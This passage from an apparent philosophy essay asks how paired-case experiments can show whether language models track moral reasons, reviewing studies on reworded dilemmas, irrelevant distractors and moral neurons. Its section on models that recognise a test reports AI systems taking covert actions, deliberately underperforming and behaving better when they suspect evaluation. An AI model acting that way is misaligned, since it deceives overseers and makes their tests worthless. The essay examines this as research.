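She could also change her policy instead of the files. If she decides to spare the parents of newborns as well, and tells the program, it should start sparing them. This is the only variation that tests whether the program follows *her* reasons. The experiments on language models described below mostly change the facts of a case, not the wishes of the person in charge, so they test only part of what the tracking condition requires.

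The lender still has to decide beforehand which facts are relevant, and someone who disagrees with her about illness will read the same results differently.

### Changing a fact that matters

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did something like the third step. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and made small changes to the wording that greatly changed the meaning. A final sample of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 for extremely unethical to +4 for extremely ethical. Four language models rated both versions, ten times each.

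The average ratings for four of the scenarios show the pattern:

| Original and reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win / running on the course to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
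| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios, but changed less than people's when the scenarios were reworded. Testing only the original scenarios might therefore have suggested that the models judged as people do. Rewording a scenario moved people's average rating by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's responses in psychological experiments.

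This counts against the claim that these models tracked the considerations that mattered to the people in the study. GPT-4o-mini seems to have responded to the general look of the marathon sentence, in which somebody wants to win and probably cheats.

However, people's ratings are an imperfect standard. People disagreed more about many of the reworded scenarios than about the originals, and some of the reworded ones were very strange, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. It is also unclear how much a rating should change when someone volunteers at a fallout shelter instead of a runaway shelter. The models may also have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although their instructions said that surprising words were not errors. These problems don't explain why GPT-4o-mini approved equally of freeing the innocent and the guilty. But the models were already old or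 small in 2025, so the results are little evidence of what a stronger model would do.

### Changing a fact that does not matter

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material changes a model's moral choices. They collected 30 images and 30 short stories with no bearing on the moral question, such as a story about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They then put a story before a dilemma and measured how the model's choice changed.

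The worst result came from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. In scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that it would follow the moral rule by more than 30% on average. It evidently wasn't tracking the victim's need well. But pleasant and neutral stories also made this model behave worse, so the extra text may have confused it regardless of mood. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, showed no statistically significant change in most comparisons where it judged other people's behaviour.

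Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who are supposedly more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Some critics doubt these experiments, but even if the effects are real, people could still have guidance control, because Fischer and Ravizza never required them to respond to reasons perfectly. A machine that is occasionally affected by irrelevant details may likewise be responsive enough for some purposes.

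How often a model changes its answer to an identical text also matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers found that 7.5% of the verdicts changed after small edits, such as a change in the weather, but the models also changed their verdicts on 4–13% of the dilemmas when they judged the same text again. The edits may therefore have had little effect of their own.

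Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, well above this background level. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas, covering all kinds of alteration, and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. If the point of view is irrelevant, the changed verdicts count against the claim that the models tracked who had behaved badly.

Point of view may be some evidence about what happened, because people often tell stories in their own favour. A sensible judge could trust a stranger's account more than one from someone who wants forgiveness. But the retellings contained the same events, and the model had no second witness. A judge who changes a quarter of his verdicts because of who is telling the story should be able to give that as his reason.

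The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. They varied where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation or the verdict came first, and in one version they gave the dilemma with no instructions. Only 35.7% of the combinations of model and dilemma produced the same verdict under all three procedures they compared. Some of this disagreement may come from the measurement, because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and human annotators agreed on those categories only 66.1% of the time. Still, the result matters for certification, because if two companies built products on the same model with different instructions, a test of one product might not hold for the other.

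### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Researchers have also asked models to name the relevant considerations instead of giving a verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) hid the relevant features of a case among irrelevant details and found that several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant ones. A year later, a group that included some of the same researchers used newer models and a different method, and reached a more optimistic conclusion.

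Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 moral cases for *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* and added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories to them. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the added material. To compare the lists, the researchers used software that represents a text's meaning as a vector (a sequence of numbers), and measured the cosine of the angle between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

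The average similarity between a model's answers to the clean and noisy versions of a case ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Two lists of moral considerations will sound somewhat alike even if they concern different cases, so the researchers also measured the similarity between each model's answers to unrelated cases, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. Every model's answers to the two versions of the same case were clearly more alike than that. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were mostly about.

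Kilov and colleagues warn that such stability is "necessary but not sufficient" for moral sensitivity, because a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would be perfectly stable. This worry seems a little too strong for their own results. Such a model would also give that answer to unrelated cases, so the two similarity scores would be equal, and they were not. But unrelated cases differ in almost every respect, so a model could distinguish a story about a betrayed friend from one about a corrupt official without being able to notice one decisive fact in either.

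*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also takes an optimistic view. It compares rubrics, which list the points a good moral analysis of a case should cover. Rubrics written by leading models included 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people, along with many others. A long list is more likely to include the right considerations by chance, but a model that found over four-fifths of them presumably recognised many of them.

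These findings are compatible with the unstable verdicts. Like Mele's agoraphobic, a model could recognise the relevant reasons without acting on them. For example, it could list the same considerations for both versions of a case and then reach opposite verdicts. The lists support the claim that a machine can identify moral reasons, but don't show that these reasons determine what it does. Kilov and colleagues also caution against drawing conclusions about moral competence in practice.

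### Whether a stated reason was the real one

If a language model says that it spared a debtor because he was ill, we still need to test whether his illness made the difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that such explanations may be rationalisations that fit a verdict without having caused it. In their standard procedure, the model gave its verdict first and its explanation afterwards. A language model produces its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it.

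The paired-case test can expose some false explanations. Suppose the erratic program explains all its decisions but never mentions the street in the 150 files where a new street changed the outcome. Those explanations leave out something that made a difference. Whether or not they are sincere, the lender can't rely on them to learn why the program spared somebody.

If an explanation passes this check, the stated reason may well be one cause of the decision. But there may be others, because the lender can test only the alternatives she has thought of.

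Another approach is to look inside the model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 models for neurons, small units of their internal computation, that seem to be involved in moral judgement. Such neurons might respond to particular words, or to the usual subjects of moral examples, rather than to whether something is right or wrong. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in a word that is neither good nor bad in itself, such as "with" and "without" or "before" and "after". They made similar pairs about other norms for comparison.

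If the neurons were specific to morality, suppressing their influence should have affected the moral pairs more than the others. Without an added cue, this happened in only four of the 14 models, and in only two once the researchers allowed for the size of the original difference. They conclude that the remaining effect followed the subject matter of the moral pairs more than the moral standard. This is evidence that at least some apparently moral neurons respond to a proxy, as the classifier responded to snow, but not that the whole model does, because other parts of it could distinguish right from wrong in some way that the method missed.

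### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the system would behave the same way when it isn't being tested. Language models have learned from published text that includes the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* notes that when a model steadily refuses to do something wrong in a published scenario, it may have a robust disposition to refuse, or it may have recognised the scenario. Haas and her co-authors therefore want questions that no model has seen. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

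New questions only partly solve the problem, because a model may notice that a situation is artificial even if it is new. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%.

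The improvement would be impressive evidence that the models had become responsive to the reasons against deception if they had not often mentioned, in their written reasoning, that they might be undergoing an evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

Another pair of cases differs in whether anyone is testing the model. Being tested is no reason to be more honest, so a model whose honesty depends on it is tracking the wrong thing. Such a model's good behaviour in a test doesn't show that it would respond to the same reasons elsewhere. This comparison is difficult to make because researchers have to convince the model that nobody is testing it while they test it.

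The manufacturer of the debt software could exploit the same weakness. If he knew that lenders tested programs with 200 nearly identical files, he could program his software to spare sick debtors whenever it received such a batch. The lender would do better to mix a few altered files into her ordinary work, as long as this harms no real debtor.

### How much a perfect result would prove

A clear failure is easier to interpret than a success. If the relevant fact changes in many different cases and the system's response does not, the system isn't tracking that fact. Its defenders can say that the fact was irrelevant or that the failures were too rare to matter, but they can't explain the result by pointing to how well the system usually does.

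Passing every test does not prove that a system will never fail. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the probability that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so a system with a failure rate above $3/n$ would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. Two hundred files handled without error are thus compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that a weapon attacks wrongly less than once in 10,000 times, its makers would need about 30,000 tests without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of situation they had sampled. If nobody thought to test it on trucks evacuating a school from a flood, no number of tests on dry roads would show whether the weapon would attack them.

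Suppose a machine passed every paired case anyone could devise. That would satisfy those who think tracking is just dependable covariation, but not those who think only an agent can respond to reasons, because their objection is not about how the machine behaves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates moral competence from moral agency, which includes acting *for* moral reasons and bearing responsibility. A follower of Dennett would disagree, but more paired cases wouldn't settle the dispute, since the two sides can agree about every response the machine would give.

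A perfect result also wouldn't show that a human is in control. The hospital robot that avoids warm things would pass every test in which a patient steps in front of it, whether or not the staff know why. Finding out who controls a system requires testing people as well as the machine. The lender could take the 200 altered files and write down, before running the careful program, which debtors she expects it to spare. If she is usually right, she has some understanding of what the program does, which the tracing condition requires somebody to have. If she then changes her policy and the program's decisions change to match, she has evidence that it responds to her reasons too. But if her predictions are no better than guesses, the program may be making good decisions that she doesn't understand.
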